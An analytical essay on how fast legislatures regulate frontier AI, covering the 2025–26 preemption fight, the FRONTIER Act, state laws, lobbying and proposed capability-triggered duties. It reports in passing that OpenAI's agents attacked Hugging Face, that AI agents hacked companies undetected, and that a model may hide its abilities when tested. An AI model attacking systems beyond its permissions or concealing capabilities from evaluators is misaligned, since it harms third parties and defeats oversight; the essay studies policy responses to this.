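Preemption has divided people who otherwise largely agree. In 2025 its supporters tried to displace state AI laws without first writing federal ones. Senator Ted Cruz's ten-year moratorium would have withheld federal money from states that enforced AI regulations, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). Its supporters put it in a budget bill, which the Senate can pass without 60 votes, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it through an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. A second attempt in Congress failed that December.

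President Trump then issued his executive order. It set up a task force to sue states and made those with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states", according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But the White House has other ways to influence legislators. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that a Republican's frontier AI bill was "unfixable". The bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, beat a sitting state senator in that year's primary with 69.5% of the vote and went on to win the seat.

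Unlike the earlier attempts, the June 2026 draft offered federal duties in exchange for blocking state laws. It would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years but left states free to regulate how people use them. The federal transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains. The FRONTIER Act narrowed the block to transparency, audit and incident-reporting rules, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets.

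Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for a national market. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast points out that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the association's economist assumed would happen. The bill count is also a poor guide to frontier safety law, because only three states have such laws and they share much of their wording.

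A better argument for the FRONTIER Act is that it defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws do. According to Trahan's summary, the definition covers any theft of a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. The imaginary company Larkfield would therefore have to report the theft of its model. In this respect, a federal law that displaced the state laws would improve on them.

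The main argument against preemption is that only Congress, the slowest of the legislatures involved, could then add new duties in these areas. On 16 June, 203 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans, from 42 states asked Congress to remove the three-year block, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's account of Fiefia's bill. The legislators warned that companies would use the block in court to attack state laws. If a new danger appeared in the second year of the block, California couldn't respond with a new rule for developers, however clear the evidence was.

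Trahan's revised version addresses this by making federal law a minimum. The smaller problem that remains is deciding which state laws are "more protective". For example, a state might require faster incident reports than Congress does but weaker audits. Companies also gain less from a minimum, because they could still face different rules in every state.

Knapp (2026) argues in *Congress needs an AI framework now* that Congress should stop letting the dispute over preempting state law hold up safety rules that have wider support. Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which lobbies for AI safety laws. Congress could pass those rules without addressing state law. Courts would then displace only the state provisions that conflicted with them. But preemption is what many Republicans and companies want from the bill. If Democrats remove it, they may lose the four Republican senators they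 need.

### Committees that compete

Committee chairs have reasons to keep control of the subjects their committees cover. A chair decides which bills get hearings and which executives must testify, and companies with business before the committee pay attention to its members. The House splits frontier AI between a science committee that oversees federal research and a commerce committee that writes consumer protection law. In the Senate, one committee covers both fields, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025).

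Some members want a new panel to bring work on AI together. In October Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, wouldn't rule one out. In November Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Ruben Gallego asked the party leaders for a select committee on AI, while Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both chambers. On 1 December Van Hollen lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position. The House could create its panel through the rules it adopts in January, as National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) explains.

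The chairs have reasonable objections to a new panel, but Congress has solved this problem before. The commerce committee knows consumer law, while a new panel would need time to hire staff and might know less about the agencies it was instructing. If the panel could hold hearings but not send bills to the floor, it would also add another step. In 2002 the House created a temporary nine-member committee to combine its standing committees' recommendations on a Department of Homeland Security. The standing committees contributed what they knew, but none could hold up the whole bill, and the House passed it about five weeks after creating the temporary committee.

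### Too few experts

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise its committees on technical subjects such as nuclear weapons and genetic engineering. A new Republican majority closed the office in 1995, saving about $22 million a year, and cut House committee staff by a third. Critics complained that the office's studies took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere. The complaint about speed is relevant to AI, since companies would replace a model before a two-year study of it was finished.

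A legislator without expert staff can't easily tell whose figures to believe. If a company claims that a safety test costs $50 million and an advocate claims it costs $500,000, the legislator may split the difference or wait. Lobbyists gain influence over such legislators by offering free expert help.

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, said Congress was in many ways "starting from scratch" on AI, according to *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a 'moment of revolution'* (Jalonick, 2023). That autumn he and three colleagues held nine forums with more than 150 experts. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) describes the result, a 31-page report of recommendations released in May 2024. After 11 months of study, Congress had not yet written a bill based on what it had learned.

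Congress's shortage of technical expertise was less serious by 2026. Obernolte has a graduate degree in AI, and the FRONTIER Act is a detailed bill. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has had a technology assessment team since 2019. In June the Science Committee voted to ask the office for a study of liquid cooling in AI data centres. More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate incidents quickly and brief colleagues, though a caucus has no formal power to advance a bill.

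Technical uncertainty still delays particular decisions. The Science Committee's bill on the federal testing office would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte, its author, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, the yearly average in the June draft. He then withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on the number of technical experts the office could hire. Legislators who doubted that the budget was adequate approved it anyway and left the problem for later.

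### Lobbying and election spending

Lobbying against a bill is easier than lobbying for it, because supporters have to win in every committee and both chambers, while opponents need to win only once. The same amount of money therefore achieves more when spent defending current law, and this advantage grows with the number of people or bodies that can block a bill.

Leading the Future, a political committee that supports the AI industry, had $100 million for the 2026 elections. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* reports that the committee spent more than $8 million trying to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Spending on that scale can also discourage legislators in other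 districts from sponsoring similar bills, because they might become targets too.

Groups that want limits on AI also have money. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Irreplaceable, a group that wants to halt all frontier development, started a seven-figure campaign in early December. These sums are much smaller than Leading the Future's, but they don't include everything the industry's critics spent.

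The effect of the money is harder to show. Truthout reports that the five members of a House Democratic commission on AI received unusually large support from AI-linked donors, and suggests that the spending was meant to shape the party's policy. Leading the Future had endorsed one co-chair, Josh Gottheimer. Yet the co-chairs rejected the June draft, which two technology trade groups supported, and said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". At least on that occasion, donations didn't win their support. The industry's money also didn't stop voters from electing Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, to Congress.

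For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington and found little connection between a side's resources and whether it won. On most of the issues, policy hadn't changed after four years. They suggest that current law already reflects earlier lobbying, so wealthy groups often need only prevent change. AI companies need only do the same at the federal level, because there is no frontier safety statute to repeal.

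### Voluntary accords

A promise by companies can make a law seem less urgent. On 2 June 2026, two days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it also relied mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, but left room for later regulation.

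A legislator who is unsure about a bill can now propose waiting to see whether the accord works. That is sensible if the accord has a deadline and someone outside the companies reports on the results. Otherwise, no result would ever count as failure. Given the developers' record on promises to pause, Congress had reason to ask for both.

There isn't good evidence that the accord delayed a federal law. The FRONTIER Act had been waiting in committee for two months when the companies signed, and the House's election break would have held it up anyway. Voluntary commitments can even speed up legislation. SB 53 was based on existing company practice, so its wording had already been tested and the companies had less to object to.

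### When slowness is worth having

James Madison defended slow lawmaking in *The Federalist* No. 62 (1788). He wrote that American governments were especially prone to "the facility and excess of law-making", and that requiring a second chamber's consent would help prevent it. He accepted that this check would sometimes block good laws. Citizens must obey a statute even if they opposed it, which is a strong reason to require more than a short-lived majority.

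In 2025, the Senate checked the House by blocking a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The House had passed the moratorium as part of the budget bill, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. With only one chamber, it might have become law. The Senate protected the only frontier safety laws the United States has, although people who want AI regulation tend to regard the second chamber as an obstacle.

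Speed can also produce a poorly targeted law. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill provides for emergency shutdowns, but it covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. A committee hearing can expose such a gap, but delay improves a bill only if someone uses the time to work on it. Broadband Breakfast was still describing the same limits in late November.

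Slow procedure also protects people from abuse of power. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that after the federal government ordered restrictions on two Anthropic models in June, members of both parties asked what legal authority it had, a legal technology company sued, and the Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions by the end of the month. A legislature would have had to give its reasons before acting. But the department could correct itself within weeks, which Congress rarely does.

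Colorado's experience is more ambiguous. The state passed a broad AI act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a lighter law based on notices, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing. A sceptic of early regulation can say that the state acted before it knew what would work. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports the Electronic Privacy Information Center's objection that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". If the first act was sound, Colorado gave way to pressure, and more deliberation in 2024 would not have prevented that.

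These benefits come from the steps that give people a chance to find mistakes or refuse consent, which are publishing a draft for comment, holding hearings and requiring a second chamber's agreement. The FRONTIER Act's first seven weeks were useful in this way. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all criticised the June draft. The bill that followed had a much narrower preemption clause.

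Most of the 19 weeks between the bill's introduction and early December are harder to defend. Trahan's rewriting was real work, and an election gives voters a say. But disputes over committee jurisdiction don't test whether a law is wise. Making a committee approve a bill again after it passed unanimously doesn't either, although a new Congress should be free to reject what the old one wanted. The Science Committee also deliberated too little at its June markup. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to withdraw a bill on measuring data centres' energy and water use if she offered an amendment on how that use affects nearby communities. She didn't offer it, so the committee never debated her idea.

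The 60-vote rule and the veto are harder to judge. They force a majority to find wider agreement, and a law that both parties supported is less likely to be repealed after the next election. The dispute over preemption also raises a real question about which voters' consent is needed. But the case for these checks depends on things staying roughly the same when a bill fails. They usually do when the bill is about food labels. With frontier AI, the law stays the same while companies build more capable models, so the public's exposure to danger can grow without anyone voting for it. Political scientists call this **policy drift**. It doesn't justify passing just any bill, but it means that senators who block one are also choosing how much risk the public will face.

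## How quickly legislatures have acted after a warning

Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models took effect more than four years after its AI law was proposed. The table gives dates for these and eight other laws. Times for the AI laws are measured from when a bill or draft appeared, while times for the older American laws are measured from a disaster, so the two groups measure different things.

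| Law | Clock starts | Signed or issued | Main duties apply | Months to signature | Months from signature to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Bill, 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| New York RAISE Act | Bill, 5 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Bill of the same name, 3 February 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | 5.0 | 5.9; 17.9 |
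| California SB 813 (voluntary scheme) | Bill, 21 February 2025 | 9 September 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 18.6 | 3.7 |
| California AB 1405 | Bill, 21 February 2025 | 9 September 2026 | 1 January 2029 | 18.6 | 27.8 |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | General-purpose models 2 August 2025; most high-risk uses 2 December 2027 | 37.7 | 13.6; 41.6 |
| China's generative AI measures | Draft, 11 April 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
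| US drug law of 1938 | Doctors report deaths, 11 October 1937 | 25 June 1938 | Same day for new drugs | 8.4 | 0 |
| Patriot Act | Attacks, 11 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | Mostly the same day | 1.5 | 0 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Enron's bankruptcy, 2 December 2001 | 30 July 2002 | Partly the same day; auditor registration 22 October 2003 | 7.9 | 0; 14.8 |

### The American AI laws

How long California's act took depends on the starting date. LegiScan's *CA SB53* shows that it went from introduction to signature in under nine months, but counting from Senator Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, gives almost 20 months. The final wording came together quickly, though. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reports that Wiener's office changed SB 53 after the expert report of June 2025, and the legislature passed it that September.

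The official introduction date of Illinois's SB 315, January 2025, is misleading. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*, the bill entered the state senate as a set of technical changes to a law on predatory loans. Senators replaced the whole text in May 2026. A fairer starting point is 3 February 2026, the date BillTrack50's *IL SB3312* gives for a separate bill with the AI act's name. The Illinois House then approved SB 315 unanimously (Varona, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) dates the governor's signature to 6 July, the day before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. Illinois legislators could move this fast partly because California had already done much of the drafting and arguing.

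Much of the delay in New York came after the legislature voted. The original act would have applied from 19 March 2026, 90 days after the governor signed it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on the later amendment because she thought the act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment delays the law by more than nine months. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King (2025) believes the amended law goes no further in substance than California's.

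Some of that time is useful because New York has to staff a new office. Illinois likewise gives companies and auditors until 2028 to prepare for both the frameworks and the audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The wait for the frameworks is harder to understand, since California gave large developers only three months' notice of the same duty.

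### Europe and China

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT was released 19 months later, while the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating. They added duties for such models before agreeing on the main points in December 2023. If the EU had moved faster, it might have passed a law in 2022 that didn't cover frontier AI at all.

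The EU legislated slowly but still wasn't ready to apply its rules on time. Those for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed weren't finished, so in November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement. Parliament and the member states both backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for most of these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The earlier of these new dates is 79 months after the Commission first proposed the rules.

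China's agencies were much faster. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT's release, took comments for a month, and issued the final version with six other agencies in July 2023. No legislature voted on the rules, because the agencies relied on powers they already had under laws on cybersecurity and data. The agencies made concessions in the final version, which requires providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy instead of requiring generated content to be true and accurate, and exempts systems that companies don't offer to the public in China.

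China acted quickly partly because no opposition or court could have blocked the measures, a condition a democracy would not want to copy. The speed also came from delegated power, which democratic governments use routinely. The comparison with frontier safety law is loose because the Chinese measures largely aim to control what chatbots tell the public.

### California after the attack on Hugging Face

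California took about 18 months to pass the two AI audit bills that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes the bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, as the nation's first standards for outside AI audits. Both were under consideration before the attack. LegiScan's *CA SB813* and Plural's *AB 1405* give an introduction date of 21 February 2025, and a letter from the Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, supported the bills as a pair on 22 June.

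SB 813 lets California's Government Operations Agency recognise "independent verification organizations" with the expertise to assess AI models. The scheme is voluntary, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 sets rules for the auditors, who may not, for example, negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The agency must set up a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that day nobody may sell a covered AI audit without registering. An earlier version of the bill set the date at 1 January 2027, according to the successive texts in CalMatters' *AB 1405*.

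The attack may still have helped SB 813 pass. Seven senators voted against it in January 2026, and none did on 30 August. But legislators also amended the bill repeatedly that summer, so those changes, rather than the attack, may have won over the opponents.

Newsom's executive order of 18 September is much easier to attribute. He told Politico that "after that Hugging Face incident weeks ago, we were on this", in an interview that California Political Review's *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI* (2026) reproduced. The order itself, Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), cites AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It gives the Government Operations Agency three deadlines:

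- By 16 November 2026, recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws.
- By 1 May 2027, publish the criteria for verification organizations under SB 813.
- By 1 December 2027, carry out the registry provisions of AB 1405, 13 months ahead of the statute.

A governor can hurry officials in this way but can't change the statute, so unregistered auditors can keep working until 2029. The order also doesn't require anything of developers.

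The agency had to consider recommending at least four changes: placing verification organizations inside the largest developers' laboratories, having them check the documents that SB 53 requires, adding a "kill switch" for frontier models, and widening the definition of reportable incidents to cover the recent losses of control. Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that the audits and the kill switch revived parts of SB 1047, the tougher bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

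The agency met its November deadline. Its report proposes mandatory state standards, compulsory outside testing, and a power to cap the use of AI to design more capable AI, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days. State officials could also order an immediate shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and a developer could challenge the order in court afterwards. The proposals are not binding until the legislature approves them, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

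California's legislature has not yet had the chance to act. Governor Newsom first raised the idea of a special session in September and had not ruled one out by the end of that month (CBS News, *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*). In late November he said he wanted AI legislation within 30 days and predicted that leaving it to his successor would take five or six months longer (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026).

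Governor Newsom had not called a special session by early December. The old legislature's term ended on 30 November, and all its unfinished bills died. Chris Micheli, an expert on the California legislature, told KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026) that a session was unlikely because the new members meet for about two hours on 7 December and then break until 4 January. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office on 4 January and has pledged to move quickly (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)).

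More than four months after the attack, California had sued OpenAI and drawn up a detailed plan, but it hadn't passed a law imposing a new duty on developers in response. An ordinary bill introduced in January would take effect at the start of 2028, over 17 months after the attack. An urgency bill could take effect immediately but needs two-thirds of the votes in each house, and SB 813 won more than that.

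Newsom did sign one binding safety rule that autumn, but it applies to a different kind of company. AB 1864 requires firms that synthesise genetic material to verify their customers and check what they ship, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The rule could stop someone from obtaining a dangerous sequence, whichever AI model helped plan the order. California's deadline for introducing bills is in February, so this one was probably also introduced before the attack.

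### Three laws that followed disasters

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that policy changes when three things coincide: a problem people can see, a solution already worked out, and favourable politics. The three older laws in the table fit this pattern.

In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and the company hadn't tested the mixture for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No federal law required safety tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

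Congress passed the new food and drug law a little over eight months after the deaths, but it had been arguing about the law for five years, since the first bill in June 1933. After the deaths, it also added a requirement that companies show the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, which the original bill had not included.

The Patriot Act was faster still. The Justice Department sent Congress a draft eight days after the September 11 attacks. It could act so quickly because officials had sought several of the draft's surveillance powers for years. The Senate passed the final bill by 98 votes to 1. Nobody in Congress disputed who was to blame, and members feared a second attack.

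Congress was slower to act after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 amid an accounting fraud. The House passed a fairly mild bill the following April. Senator Paul Sarbanes's stronger bill was still waiting for a vote in the full Senate on 25 June 2002, when the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to a $3.8 billion accounting fraud. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act 35 days later. The stronger bill might well have stalled without the second scandal.

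The attack on Hugging Face met some of the same conditions. The public could see it, OpenAI had admitted responsibility, and legislators already had drafts on audits and shutdowns. But nobody died, and the president dismissed the larger danger. The attack produced plans more readily than laws, which is consistent with Kingdon's account.

These three laws are famous because they passed, which makes them a poor guide to what usually happens. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, a bipartisan amendment on background checks failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax. Congress responded by making credit freezes free, but it did not impose a general duty on companies to keep personal data secure. A fair estimate of legislative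 delay would start from a list of disasters and include those that never led to a law. Warnings without a disaster presumably lead to laws even less often.

### Whether haste made poor law

The law professor Roberta Romano made the best-known case against quick legislation in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She argued that Congress had adopted corporate governance rules without looking at the research on whether they worked. One rule stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited, although most of the studies Romano reviewed had found no evidence that such services made audits worse. Reformers had promoted many of the rules for years, and because of the crisis they passed without much scrutiny. A bill prepared in advance can therefore pass quickly even if its provisions are untested.

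The costs surprised people too. The Securities and Exchange Commission had estimated that the act's rule on internal financial controls would cost companies an average of about $91,000 a year. A 2005 survey of mostly large companies put the first-year cost at more than $4 million each. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from the most expensive part.

Defenders of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act can point to *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), in which Coates and Srinivasan reviewed the research. They found that compliance costs had fallen over time and that financial reporting seemed to have improved, though they couldn't say whether the benefits exceeded the costs. The law professor John Coffee argued in 2012 that critics compare hasty reform with careful reform when the real alternative is usually no reform. He reasoned that ordinary investors are scattered and pay attention only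 in a crisis, while the industry lobbies all year. Frontier AI probably has the same imbalance, since a few companies follow every bill closely.

The Patriot Act is harder to defend. The House Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a more cautious version, but House leaders replaced it with a new text that most members had little time to read. The government later relied on one section to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised this, and a federal oversight board had already found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In the act's defence, it removed barriers between intelligence officers and criminal investigators, a change the 9/11 Commission also supported. But a legislature can take more than a decade to recover power it granted in weeks,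 so California's proposed shutdown power also deserves scrutiny.

The 1938 drug law is the strongest example in favor of acting quickly. It required companies to prove that a drug was safe. The requirement came late and under pressure, and it had gaps, because companies did not have to prove that a drug worked. Yet it let Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, keep asking for more evidence about the sedative thalidomide from 1960 onwards. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, and never went on general sale in the United States.

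A disaster can also speed up how a law is carried out. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for audits in 2000 and $27 million for other work, which gave Andersen a reason not to upset its client. After Enron collapsed, Sarbanes-Oxley created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, and American audit firms had to register with it within 15 months. AI auditors have a similar conflict. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reported. AB 1405 gives California almost 28 months to open its registry of AI auditors, and even Newsom's accelerated date allows nearly 15 months.

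### How far AI moves while a bill does

METR's **time horizon**, the most widely used measure of progress in AI agents, is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months. Dividing the number of months a law takes to pass by the doubling time gives the number of doublings in that period.

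| Law | To signature, 7-month doubling | To signature, 4.3-month doubling | To main duties, 7-month doubling | To main duties, 4.3-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Illinois SB 315 (to audits) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| California SB 53 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| New York RAISE Act | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| California SB 813 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
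| EU AI Act (to general-purpose duties) | 5.4 | – | 7.3 | – |

The EU's passage began before 2023, so the faster rate doesn't apply to all of it. The figures for dates after January 2026 are based on the assumption that the trend has continued.

Because the doublings compound, small differences in the table mean large differences in the length of tasks models can manage. Suppose the best model could manage one-hour tasks when a bill appeared. At the faster rate, the best model would manage tasks of nearly seven hours by the time a law with SB 53's timetable applied, and about 34 hours with the RAISE Act's. A detailed test that legislators wrote for the first model would then apply to a very different one.

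But a time horizon measures ability, mostly at software tasks, and danger needn't grow at the same rate. A model with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as likely to help someone make a virus. A model also fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its time horizon, which matters less to a criminal who can try again than to a company that needs reliable work.

How much value a law loses with each doubling depends on what it requires. A rule that names a particular benchmark may be useless after two doublings, whereas a duty to report stolen model weights would apply just as well after ten and, if anything, would be worth more, because the stolen model could do more. The doublings matter most between a law's signing and its taking effect, when legislators have already decided what they want but companies are still free to ignore it. That wait accounts for more than half of the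 total for the RAISE Act and more than three-quarters for the Illinois audits.

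## Ways to write laws that respond sooner

A legislature can do some of its work before a danger appears. It can let officials fill in the details later, set duties that apply once a model gains an ability that none has yet, or give someone the power to halt a model in an emergency. Most such measures shorten the legislative delay, but outside verification mainly shortens the detection delay, and a compulsory wait between models is meant to postpone the harm itself.

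Three federal proposals from 2026 combine the devices in different ways. One is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose July text is still the latest full version. Another is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that leaked in October. The third is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August.

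### Broad duties with the details left to an agency

A statute can state a principle and leave an agency to work out what the principle requires. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would need precautions good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and would review them at least once a year.

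This shortens the legislative delay because the agency can change its requirements without a vote in Congress. The earlier illustrative example assumed that harm occurs at a constant rate of 0.02 per month and that the danger is detected after one month. Under those assumptions, the chance that harm comes first is 39.3% if a legislature then takes 24 months to act, and 13.1% if an agency takes six months.

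Anthropic's draft bill does almost nothing to let its rules adapt quickly. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also displace state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law displacing state protections should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

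Delegation fails if the agency is given an empty framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this complaint about a federal proposal from OpenAI, which explained how it would displace state law in far more detail than it covered measurement methods, danger thresholds or the bodies that would assess models. The missing details can then be late, as Europe's technical standards have been. *Law Proofing the Future* objects more broadly that special rules for new technologies tend to be brittle and to entrench incumbents. Letting an agency revise the rules makes them less brittle, but it may not help newcomers, since large companies can afford to send lawyers to every consultation.

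### Definitions that an agency can update

If an agency can update an outdated computing threshold, the legislature doesn't have to pass another bill. LawAI recommends naming a capable body to make the updates, giving it the necessary information and expertise, and requiring periodic reviews. LawAI also suggests using computing power as a first filter, complemented by tests of a model's capabilities.

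The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. As algorithms become more efficient, a company could build equally capable models below the computing threshold, and the Under Secretary couldn't bring it back under the law. The limit protects small companies from an agency that might try to extend the law's reach, but it also means that coverage can only shrink unless Congress acts.

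ARI would let the regulator adjust the computing threshold in either direction and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. Amodei's June proposals instead started at 10²⁵ operations, which leaves more room for gains in efficiency. An agency with discretion over the threshold might use it badly, by exempting a favoured company or by covering thousands of harmless models.

### Duties that begin at a stated capability

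A legislature can also pass a rule now that applies only once a model has a specified ability, such as coaching a novice through making a virus. This gives legal force to the if-then commitment described earlier. It can eliminate the legislative delay for that danger, because the law is already in place when the ability appears.

Amodei has proposed something similar. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes his proposed checkpoints, where a developer whose model had reached a threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing or deploying it. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, his November version would let regulators block the training or release of models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

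ARI's blueprint is more specific about who chooses the triggers. Each developer's framework would have to cover five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- automated AI research;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

For each risk on the list, the developer would state the thresholds at which it must respond and the point at which it must notify the government. A federal regulator would decide whether these were adequate. The regulator could add a risk to the list but couldn't remove one.

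A trigger depends on the reliability of its test, and a capable model may detect that it is being tested and hide what it can do. A list of triggers also does not cover dangers that nobody foresaw, so the blueprint includes an emergency power.

### Licensed verifiers that revise their own tests

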